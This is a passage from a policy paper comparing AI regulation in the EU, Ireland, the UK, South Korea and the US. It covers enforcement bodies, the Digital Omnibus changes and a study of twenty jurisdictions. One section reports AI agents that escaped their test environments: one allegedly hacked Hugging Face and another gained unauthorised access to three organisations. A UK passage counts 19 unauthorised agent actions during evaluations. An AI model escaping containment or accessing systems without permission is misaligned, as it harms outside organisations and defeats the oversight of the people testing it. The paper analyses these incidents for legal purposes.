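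This threshold is less rigid than Wang and colleagues' criticism of such technical thresholds suggests. The Commission can change the number without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as how many businesses in the EU use it.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code is soft law, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Others have to show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

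The safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that sometimes recommends the wrong dose of insulin does not obviously fit any of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a mistake that hurts one patient at a time could easily not count as systemic. European law therefore gives the chatbot's developer duties that American law does not, but it does not clearly require the developer to make sure the chatbot recommends the right dose.

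### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission works through its AI Office, which is not an independent agency. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's developer, test the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market.

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

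No other body can enforce the rules on models, so nobody can step in if the AI Office is slow or short of staff. The Omnibus provides that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding depends on each year's budget negotiations.

### Fifteen authorities in Ireland

The Act's heaviest duties on uses of AI apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these fall in the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Companies that supply them must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority to enforce these rules, and a notifying authority to approve the outside bodies that check some products before sale.

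The Act gives countries considerable freedom in choosing their enforcers. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency, the first in the EU, while Ireland relied mostly on existing bodies. The Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) lists 15 competent authorities, and The Irish Times (2026) still reported that number in August 2026.

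| Field | Irish authorities |
|---|---|
| Finance and consumers | Central Bank of Ireland; Competition and Consumer Protection Commission |
| Communications and data | Commission for Communications Regulation; Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator); Data Protection Commission |
| Transport | Commission for Railway Regulation; Marine Survey Office; National Transport Authority; Minister for Transport |
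| Health and safety | Health and Safety Authority; Health Products Regulatory Authority; Health Service Executive |
| Work and business | Workplace Relations Commission; Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| Energy and water | Commission for Regulation of Utilities |

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), written for Irish legislators, lists 15 bodies that Ireland has designated under the Act. Fourteen are market surveillance authorities, and the other, the Minister for Transport, is only a notifying authority. Ireland has also named nine bodies, including the Ombudsman for Children, that protect fundamental rights and can obtain documents about high-risk systems. Two bodies are on both lists, so 22 separate bodies have a role, not counting the new office that coordinates them.

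That office is the AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office. Under the Irish bill, it is the country's single point of contact, helps the other authorities share information and investigate jointly, and gives them access to technical and legal expertise. The office resembles the small advisory commission that Calo proposed for American robotics, though it has more to coordinate. The bill became law in 2026 (President of Ireland, *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*), and the government had named a chairwoman and board by early August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

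The arrangement works much as supporters of sector agencies would want for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the Central Bank of Ireland already knows the bank and can use its existing penalty procedure. It looks weaker in education, where software that grades pupils can be high-risk but none of the 15 authorities has schools as its main field.

Some of the authorities may also have conflicting interests. The Health Service Executive runs public hospitals, so it is likely to use the kind of AI it helps supervise, much as the FAA does in air traffic control. The AI Office of Ireland has to promote AI innovation as well as coordinate enforcement. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a minister described Ireland as home to many of the world's leading model providers. Like state bank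 examiners in America, Irish officials might feel pressure to protect the local economy, but that pressure should matter less because the Commission supervises the models.

### Cars, drones and medical devices

AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a heart monitor, or is itself the product, and product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections, which the Act treats very differently.

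Section A covers products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Their makers must comply with both the AI Act and the product law, normally through one assessment. Section B covers products such as cars, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements do not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sector's own law.

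The civil aviation entry covers drones, including their parts and remote-control equipment. If a delivery drone uses AI to avoid helicopters, its maker answers to aviation authorities under aviation law. This preserves the kind of expertise that helped the FAA understand radio frequencies and low-flying gliders. But nobody knows when the AI requirements will arrive, because under the Omnibus sector laws are expected to incorporate them "in due course," with no date set for aviation.

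Manufacturers in several Section A industries wanted the lighter treatment of Section B. Legislators granted it to machinery, citing its "specific nature", but did not explain how a factory robot differs in this respect from a lift. As a condition, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving them as part of a separate revision of the device laws. Device makers argue that they already document risks and undergo outside assessment, so a second law mostly adds paperwork and may delay useful products. In the Omnibus, the legislators reply that the AI Act deals with problems that product law may miss, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. For example, a device assessor may carefully check that a skin-cancer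 detector works on average, but not whether it works on dark skin.

The Omnibus offers a compromise for the products still in Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law gives equal or better protection. This could settle much of the argument about devices, since it would require comparing the two laws duty by duty. Moving the whole industry to Section B would skip that comparison.

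The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, and the provider's stated purpose helps to decide this. But AI whose failure would endanger someone's health or safety still counts, whatever its maker says it is for. Without that rule, the narrower definition might have allowed the kind of avoidance found among American wellness products.

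### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU digital law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and warns companies not to treat it as a general pause.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
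| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National schemes for supervised testing | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of real people without consent, or for child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

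The ban is a rare example of a fast horizontal rule. Wang and colleagues had named sexual images of real people as one of the few harms that might justify a rule on the technology itself. The ban prohibits supplying systems built to produce such images, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. Legislators added it to a bill already under consideration, and it applied about a year after the Commission proposed that bill.

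The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

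The law makes exceptions where sector supervision is already strong. National authorities still supervise AI in the products listed in Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as certain systems that banks, police and border agencies provide. If an AI company sold its own insulin calculator as a medical device, the Health Products Regulatory Authority would handle an Irish version of the dispute, and the AI Office would supervise the same company's general chatbot.

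A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The authority must give reasons, and the office has four months to say whether it will open a case. This puts the authority in a much better position than the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which the Office of Thrift Supervision kept out of Washington Mutual. But the national authority cannot take over if the AI Office declines.

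Because the AI Office can supervise systems within a corporate group, a developer cannot avoid it by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. But ownership now affects who supervises a system. If a model developer buys a small software company that uses its model, supervision of the software may move from Dublin to Brussels even if the product has not changed. The rules stay the same, so companies have less to gain from such a move than American banks had from changing charters.

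### A hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose a software company in Cork uses an American developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applications. A supermarket chain in Galway buys the tool. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so from December 2027 each company has its own duties.

| Company | What it answers for | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation on the model, information for the software company, copyright policy, training summary, and safety duties if the model poses systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office |
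| Software company | Risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, and its own assessment that the tool complies | An Irish authority, probably the Workplace Relations Commission |
| Supermarket chain | Following the instructions, putting a competent person in charge, keeping records, and telling staff and applicants about the tool | The same Irish authority |

The Data Protection Commission would also enforce the GDPR against any of them that mishandled applicants' personal data.

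Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool shortlists 60 men but only 36 women. It marks people down for gaps in their employment, and more of the women have taken time off to raise children. The model developer is unlikely to notice, because it doesn't see who gets hired. At the same rates, a small shop with 20 applicants of each sex would shortlist about six men and four women, a difference that would look like chance.

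The software company is in the best position to find the fault. It must test the tool before selling it and collect information on how the tool performs afterwards, so it can look for patterns across many employers. Giving this company the main duty is sensible, but it depends on a fairly small company knowing enough about the underlying model to work out why the tool behaves as it does.

The Omnibus strengthens the company's position here. The original Act required the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amended version explicitly includes suppliers of AI models, and breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. If an Irish investigation stalls because the authority cannot get information about the model, the authority can also ask the Commission's AI Office, which must supply what it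 considers relevant within 30 days.

If the supermarket asks a general chatbot to rank the applications instead of using a specialised tool, it is putting a general system to a high-risk use. It can then become the provider itself, with all the duties of the software company. Most supermarkets will not know this. The chatbot's developer has to help the new provider, for example by handing over technical documentation, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

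This is uncomfortably close to the disclaimer on ChatGPT Health. A sentence in the terms of use moves responsibility from the company that understands the system to a customer that doesn't. There is a case for allowing it, since a developer can hardly prepare documents for every use a customer might invent. It would be easier to accept if developers also had to look for such uses on their own servers and stop them.

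In the other variation, the model developer sells its own hiring tool. The AI Office would then supervise the tool, while an Irish authority would still supervise the supermarket as its user. A rejected applicant would have no reason to know this and might well complain to the wrong body.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The first serious test of the Commission's powers over models concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

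The AI Office judged those disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in Dublin in October that the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. Two days later, Stanciuc wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

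Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model or system on the market. An agent that escapes from a test might seem clearly excluded. The exclusion exists because regulating every experiment would burden universities and small companies that never sell anything.

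The Commission could argue that the agents' attack on Hugging Face's servers was "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately, to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. Nobody intended the agents to attack other companies, so this argument is weaker than it first appears.

The Commission would have a better argument if the model was already on the market. The developer would then have a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the model secure, and could hardly suspend that duty by calling a particular run a test. The Commission's case will therefore probably depend on facts about each model, such as whether the version that escaped was the one customers could buy, or close enough to count as the same model. The outcome could differ between the two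 companies.

If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, the Act leaves a gap before a model is released. A developer has its most capable model in its own laboratory before anyone else can use it, and an agent there can do damage without any product reaching the market. Hacking laws and civil lawsuits still apply, but they come after the damage. Aviation rules, by contrast, cover testing. Amazon needed the FAA's approval to fly its test drones even before customers could order from them, because a falling prototype hurts people just as much as a finished product.

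### Criticisms and replies

Critics say that the Act is poorly suited to AI products built by a chain of companies. Legislators designed most of it for systems with a stated purpose and added the rules on general-purpose models late. One gap between the two parts concerns fine-tuning. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Very few companies do that much, yet far less training can remove a safeguard.

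The reply is that the company will have duties as the provider of a system if it puts the altered model to a high-risk use. That covers a hiring tool, but not a company that only publishes the altered model for anyone to download. The stronger defence of the guidelines is that, without some threshold, thousands of small companies would have to document models they barely understand.

A simpler criticism, supported by good evidence, is that national capacity is uneven. Countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In mid-September Ireland described itself as one of the first six to do so, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) counted only seven of the 27 with a listed point of contact. Kroet (2025) noted that the Commission had still not published a full list. Staffing the authorities will be harder than naming them. Each must have permanent staff with an "in-depth understanding"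 of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety, and it is hard to believe that Ireland's Marine Survey Office and 13 other market surveillance authorities will each find such people.

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had warned about this when the Act was a draft. The obvious remedy is shared expertise, and the Act provides some through Ireland's new office and a panel of scientists that national authorities can consult. The Act also offers a remedy for the problem in the invented example of thirty reports and no inquiry. Providers must report serious incidents with high-risk systems, and national authorities must pass every report to the Commission. The Commission could therefore notice that a hospital in Cork and a bank in Lisbon had trouble with the same model, but only if the reports named the model. The system would also miss frequent faults that were not serious enough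 to report.

Companies complain most about duplicated duties. A medical device maker must comply with the device laws, the AI Act, the GDPR and cybersecurity rules, often dealing with different officials. The Omnibus addresses some of this duplication by letting assessment bodies apply once for approval under several laws, counting some cybersecurity compliance toward both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and limiting the AI Act's duties where product law is equally strict. Gersen's point about overlapping agencies suggests that some of the remaining duplication may be useful.

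Delay is harder to defend. The duties on hiring tools, credit scoring and school software will apply 16 months late, more than three years after the Act entered into force. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, and in setting up national authorities. Their reasoning is partly fair, because a company cannot reasonably prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But the governments that failed to set up authorities on time were among those that voted for the extension.

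For some systems, the delay will also last beyond the new date. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies. If the Cork company releases its hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the tool could rank applicants for years without any high-risk duties, unless its customers include public authorities, for which the exemption ends in August 2030. Developers of AI products change their designs often, so fewer tools may benefit than the rule allows. But the exemption gives a company a reason not to make significant improvements, which could include fixing how its tool treats women who have taken time off.

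Supporters of horizontal law can fairly say that the Act remains the only instrument in this field that places duties on the model's developer, the product's maker and its user at once. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan doubted that such a law would hold up unless legislators kept amending it. The EU amended the Act within two years, which shows that it can, but the amendments mostly postponed rules or returned matters to sector law. The only new prohibition dealt with a harm that almost nobody defends.

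## Existing regulators and AI statutes in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and found them in force only in the EU and South Korea. Most of the others rely on regulators and ministries that predate general-purpose AI, and on documents that are more often advisory than binding.

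Schwab and colleagues call the twenty jurisdictions "AI middle powers" because they host no frontier AI developer, defined as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold excludes the United States and China but not France and Canada, whose leading developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, fall below it. The sample also includes Australia, Brazil, Chile, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. These governments mostly have to deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

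### Counting provisions

Five researchers spent June and July 2026 looking for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with dangers specific to it, such as help with biological weapons. The researchers then recorded, for each relevant section, who had the duty, how firmly it was worded, and whether it had legal force.

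If a full search for, say, Peruvian rules on incident reporting found nothing, they recorded the absence. Of the 587 records, 205 are absences and 382 are provisions from 101 documents. Anthropic's Claude suggested the coding for about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come directly from the EU. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six are binding, and only two of those require a developer to test its own model.

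The study also counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. About four in five existed before they took on that role. Only 31 were set up or proposed specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that has so far only been proposed in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Commission's AI Office can act on what it finds. So in most of the jurisdictions studied, the officials who know how to test a model and those who can penalise a company work for different bodies.

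### Why a supervisor's advice can bind a bank

Of the 101 documents, 25 govern one sector rather than AI in general, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services has the most provisions, with 21. Health has eight, all from Singapore. Education has none, because the school guidance the researchers examined did not deal with harms serious enough to meet their threshold.

The 21 financial provisions come from five documents, none of which creates a legal duty. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless class 15 of the provisions as "enforceable soft law". Finance accounts for about 5% of the provisions in the sample but more than a quarter of those classed as enforceable soft law.

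| Jurisdiction | What the guidance builds on | Any provisions classed as enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Consumer protection in banking | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Operational resilience, or keeping services running when something fails | Yes |
| South Korea | Ordinary supervision of financial firms | Yes |
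| India | Ordinary supervision of financial firms | No, because an advisory committee wrote it |

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the banks it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Ignoring this guidance would not break a statute, but the central bank's staff can ask a bank about the review at their next meeting. The expert who checked the study's findings on the Emirates thought the guidance worked like law in practice, because a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. If a ministry published the same advice for the general public, nobody would have to explain ignoring it.

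This is a convincing account, but the figure of 15 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Schwab and colleagues treat a recommendation as enforceable when its issuer has enforcement powers. Financial supervisors usually have them, so their guidance was likely to score well whether or not banks followed it. The interviews are better evidence, though there are only a few. A Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A Chilean expert said that industry at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation, but that chatbots on commercial websites later began to identify themselves as AI.

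A supervisor also has to be willing to insist on changes. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a close relationship with Washington Mutual, and its examiners criticised the bank's lending for years without getting the bank to change it.

The clearest advantage of using sector agencies is speed. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's has been pending since 2024. Kenya and Nigeria have not passed theirs either. A financial supervisor can write to its banks without waiting for a general AI law, although the next head of the agency can withdraw the letter just as easily.

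### What sector rules cannot reach

Twenty-five of the 97 sector provisions apply to AI providers, but only four are about evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of those four is enforceable. Three are in guidance from Singapore's health authorities, and the fourth is in a technical report by Britain's competition authority.

Financial guidance has force because a supervisor can take away a bank's licence. The company that trained the bank's model has no such licence and may not have an office in the country. The supervisor can tell the bank to question the developer, but while a large bank may get answers, a small one may only be referred to the developer's website. Sector rules therefore have speed and force but limited reach, and all their enforceable provisions concern systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

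Financial firms already have to report data breaches, serious outages and suspicious payments, but an AI failure can fall outside all of these categories. If a bank's chatbot tells thousands of customers the wrong date for a mortgage payment, the bank may not have to report anything, because no data has leaked, the service is running normally and nobody is laundering money. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has dealt with a small part of this problem. It told firms to file a report when a suspicion arises from someone's use of generative AI or deepfakes, so it can later find the AI cases among the rest.

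Only 27 provisions in the sample concern reporting serious incidents, and 19 of them specify no consequence for failing to report. Three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are European, and the third applies to AI in Brazil's courts.

Each of these duties also has one organisation report on what it controls, such as a developer on its model or a bank on its systems. Schwab and colleagues found no body in the sample responsible for combining the reports and looking for the same failure in several places. The EU comes closest, since the Commission receives incident reports from every member state, but no rule requires anyone to compare them across models. Under Korea's financial guidelines, the supervisor is meant to keep an overall view of the AI its firms use, but this covers only one sector and depends on voluntary reports. The fault missed in the invented example of ten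 agencies and thirty reports could therefore go unnoticed in any of the twenty jurisdictions. Other fields could copy a partial remedy from finance, where some rules on operational resilience already require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause.

### What the count leaves out

The study is a working draft with some slips. For example, Schwab and colleagues describe both Britain's 44 provisions and Australia's 45 as the largest total outside the EU. They built their framework partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU unsurprisingly covers it best, as they acknowledge. No one on the team read Korean, Hebrew, Arabic or German well, so they relied on AI translation of documents in those languages, with checks by experts.

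The rule about which documents count is a more serious limitation when choosing between sector agencies and a general law. It excludes laws like the American credit statute, which binds lenders whatever tools they use and never mentions AI. Much of the case for sector agencies rests on such laws. The 22% figure therefore measures how much of the text written for general-purpose AI is binding, and the share of a bank's or hospital's AI use that falls under binding law could be much higher.

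The researchers also excluded defence and court decisions. They counted texts rather than effects, so they did not observe whether anyone sends the reports or whether a regulator reads them. Because they left out the United States and China, the study cannot show whether sector agencies do better when the developers are in their own country.

### Britain's regulators and their shared principles

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in spreading AI governance across existing regulators. In 2023 the government decided against a general AI law and instead published five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. It asked regulators to apply them in their own fields, and the following year regulators including those for medicines, finance and communications published plans for doing so. The principles are not legally binding,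 so their force comes from the laws each regulator already enforces, such as those on data protection, competition, product safety and employment.

Schwab and colleagues found 16 British documents on general-purpose AI. All 12 binding provisions are in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The competition authority has paid the most attention to developers, because they compete in a market like other businesses. In 2024 it committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies, which could leave a few firms in control of the best models.

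The competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which is voluntary and has no powers of its own. The medicines regulator is not a member. A forum like this can stop its members from giving a company contradictory advice, but it can't do much about a model developer that none of them supervises.

Finance is one of the best-equipped sectors, yet Sheldon Mills of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) thinks Britain should review whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating, because they now influence people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). The FCA faces much the same difficulty with a chatbot that talks about pensions as the FDA does with one that talks about insulin.

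### An institute that can test but not order

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists. It tests what models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and how much they would help someone trying to cause harm. Such testing can itself be risky. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 events, in ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions.

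The institute has no statutory powers and tests only the models that companies choose to give it. Narayan (2026), writing as minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government had been working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He also confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The statement was meant to reassure, but it also made clear that Britain could lose this access.

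Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same conclusion in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but points out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about a danger. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, any duty to report incidents, and adequate protection for whistleblowers.

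The committee recommended specific new rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for the people affected, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, all designed to work together. It did not recommend replacing the sector regulators. This seems better than choosing between sector agencies and one horizontal regime, because the financial regulator will still know more than a new AI body about what a bank should tell a borrower.

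### Who should direct the regulators

In 2026 the British government transferred AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Shortly afterwards Bill Gates called for national bodies that could set AI priorities across agencies, since individual regulators might overlook risks that span several sectors. Howse (2026), in *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*, noted that Britain had centralised strategy but still left regulation to the sectors. An AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, now reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan described it as leading the government's wider work on AI and mentioned no powers over regulators.

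The government has been less clear about developers. In September a spokesperson said "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and drinking water. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

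By December the government's emphasis had shifted to seeking international agreement on safeguards before passing a dedicated AI law, and it planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to do so (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory outside testing before a model's release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October clause. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had already described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

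Reynolds mainly argues that Britain depends on models built abroad and that a British law could cut it off from the newest ones. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*).

The worry that developers would withhold models from Britain to avoid a compulsory test is reasonable, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer would lose less by leaving it. But if developers would do that, they could also withhold models from the institute under the present voluntary arrangement whenever a test was inconvenient. An international agreement would solve both problems, though nobody can say when there will be one.

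### Korea's framework statute

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, which places duties on developers, took effect in January 2026, together with a presidential decree that fills in the details. Schwab and colleagues regard South Korea as the only jurisdiction outside the EU to have placed binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models.

| | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on general-purpose AI | 16 | 5 |
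| Provisions in them | 44 | 16 |
| Binding provisions | 12 | 8 |
| Where the binding provisions are | Online safety and criminal law | The Framework Act and its decree |
| Binding duty on a model's developer | None | Risk assessment and evaluation |

The Act requires "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that use AI in their products, to assess and manage risks. Operators must also be transparent, for example by labelling AI-generated content. Further duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

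For the most capable models, the Korean decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the figure in the EU AI Act. A cluster of 10,000 chips that would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days would need nearly four months to reach the Korean one. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. In Korea, the model must also be among the most advanced and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be in Korea's top category.

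The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, and leaves the government to specify in the decree which AI qualifies. Such exemptions are common, but it is unusual to set a statute's scope through subordinate legislation. The government can change a decree without a vote in the legislature, so it could widen or narrow the exemption fairly quickly.

The Act covers risks to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, among others. Unlike the EU's code for model developers, it does not name biological weapons or loss of human control.

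The Act also did not create a channel for reporting serious incidents, so Korea began by relying on a sector supervisor for these reports despite having a general AI statute. Only the financial supervisor asks for them. Its 2026 guidelines ask firms to report immediately if an AI incident that could spread through the financial system has happened or may happen. Korean firms are therefore asked to report even a concern, whereas the EU's code for model developers lets the developer judge whether a near miss matters enough to report. But the Korean guidelines are voluntary, set no deadline in hours or days, and apply to one sector. By August the government was consulting on a further rule for operators of the most capable models, which could fill part of the gap.

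### The first year in Korea

The government has spent the Act's first year on guidance rather than penalties. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that Amazon's cloud business considers Korea a useful model for other countries because of this approach. Amazon has an obvious interest in gentle enforcement. It also argued that differences between countries' rules discourage investment, and the two thresholds give that argument some support.

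In late September, companies were still unsure when the Act required them to label AI output and whether their products counted as high-impact, although detailed guidelines were available. By then the government's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them (46%) about the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The number of queries doesn't measure how many companies break the rules, and it may even be a good sign that firms are asking.

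Some of the confusion comes from the chain of companies behind an AI product. If a clothing shop makes an advertisement with a design tool that runs on another company's model, it is not obvious which of the three is responsible for labelling the picture. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November that the Act leaves it unclear who has which duty. Kang also thought it offered too little help to people harmed when an AI agent acting by itself causes an accident, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

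An amendment to the Act came into force on 21 July. Under it, public institutions should consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI receive support, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Industry was still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI, which determine whether a hospital, lender or employer has the Act's heavier duties.

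## US oversight of AI models without a new regulator

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework*, a set of recommendations to Congress published on 20 March 2026, opposed creating "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It preferred to rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry's own standards.

That preference covers "sector-specific AI applications", such as a bank's lending software or a hospital's scan reader. The White House did not assign the models these applications run on to any regulator. It came closest when it recommended that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, the most capable ones, and plan for their dangers. The recommendation would give those agencies no new power over developers.

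### What the states would lose

The White House also wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce their general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "inherently interstate", or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They also could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

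The last test is harder to apply than it looks. Illinois's ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional might pass, because an unlicensed human may not practise as a therapist either. The state's rule that licensed therapists may not let AI talk to their clients would be more likely to fail, because therapists may talk to clients themselves.

There are good reasons to prefer existing agencies, which already have staff, budgets and legal powers. A new body would take years to build, a point also made in the Georgetown study of aviation. There is also a reasonable case for preempting state rules, because a developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so a strict rule in California affects people in Ohio who had no vote on it.

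The difficulty is that no new federal body would oversee the development of models, and the states could not do it either. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials would have to find an older law that happened to fit, as they did in June.

### Up to 30 days' early access

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The administration responded with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to build a set of classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

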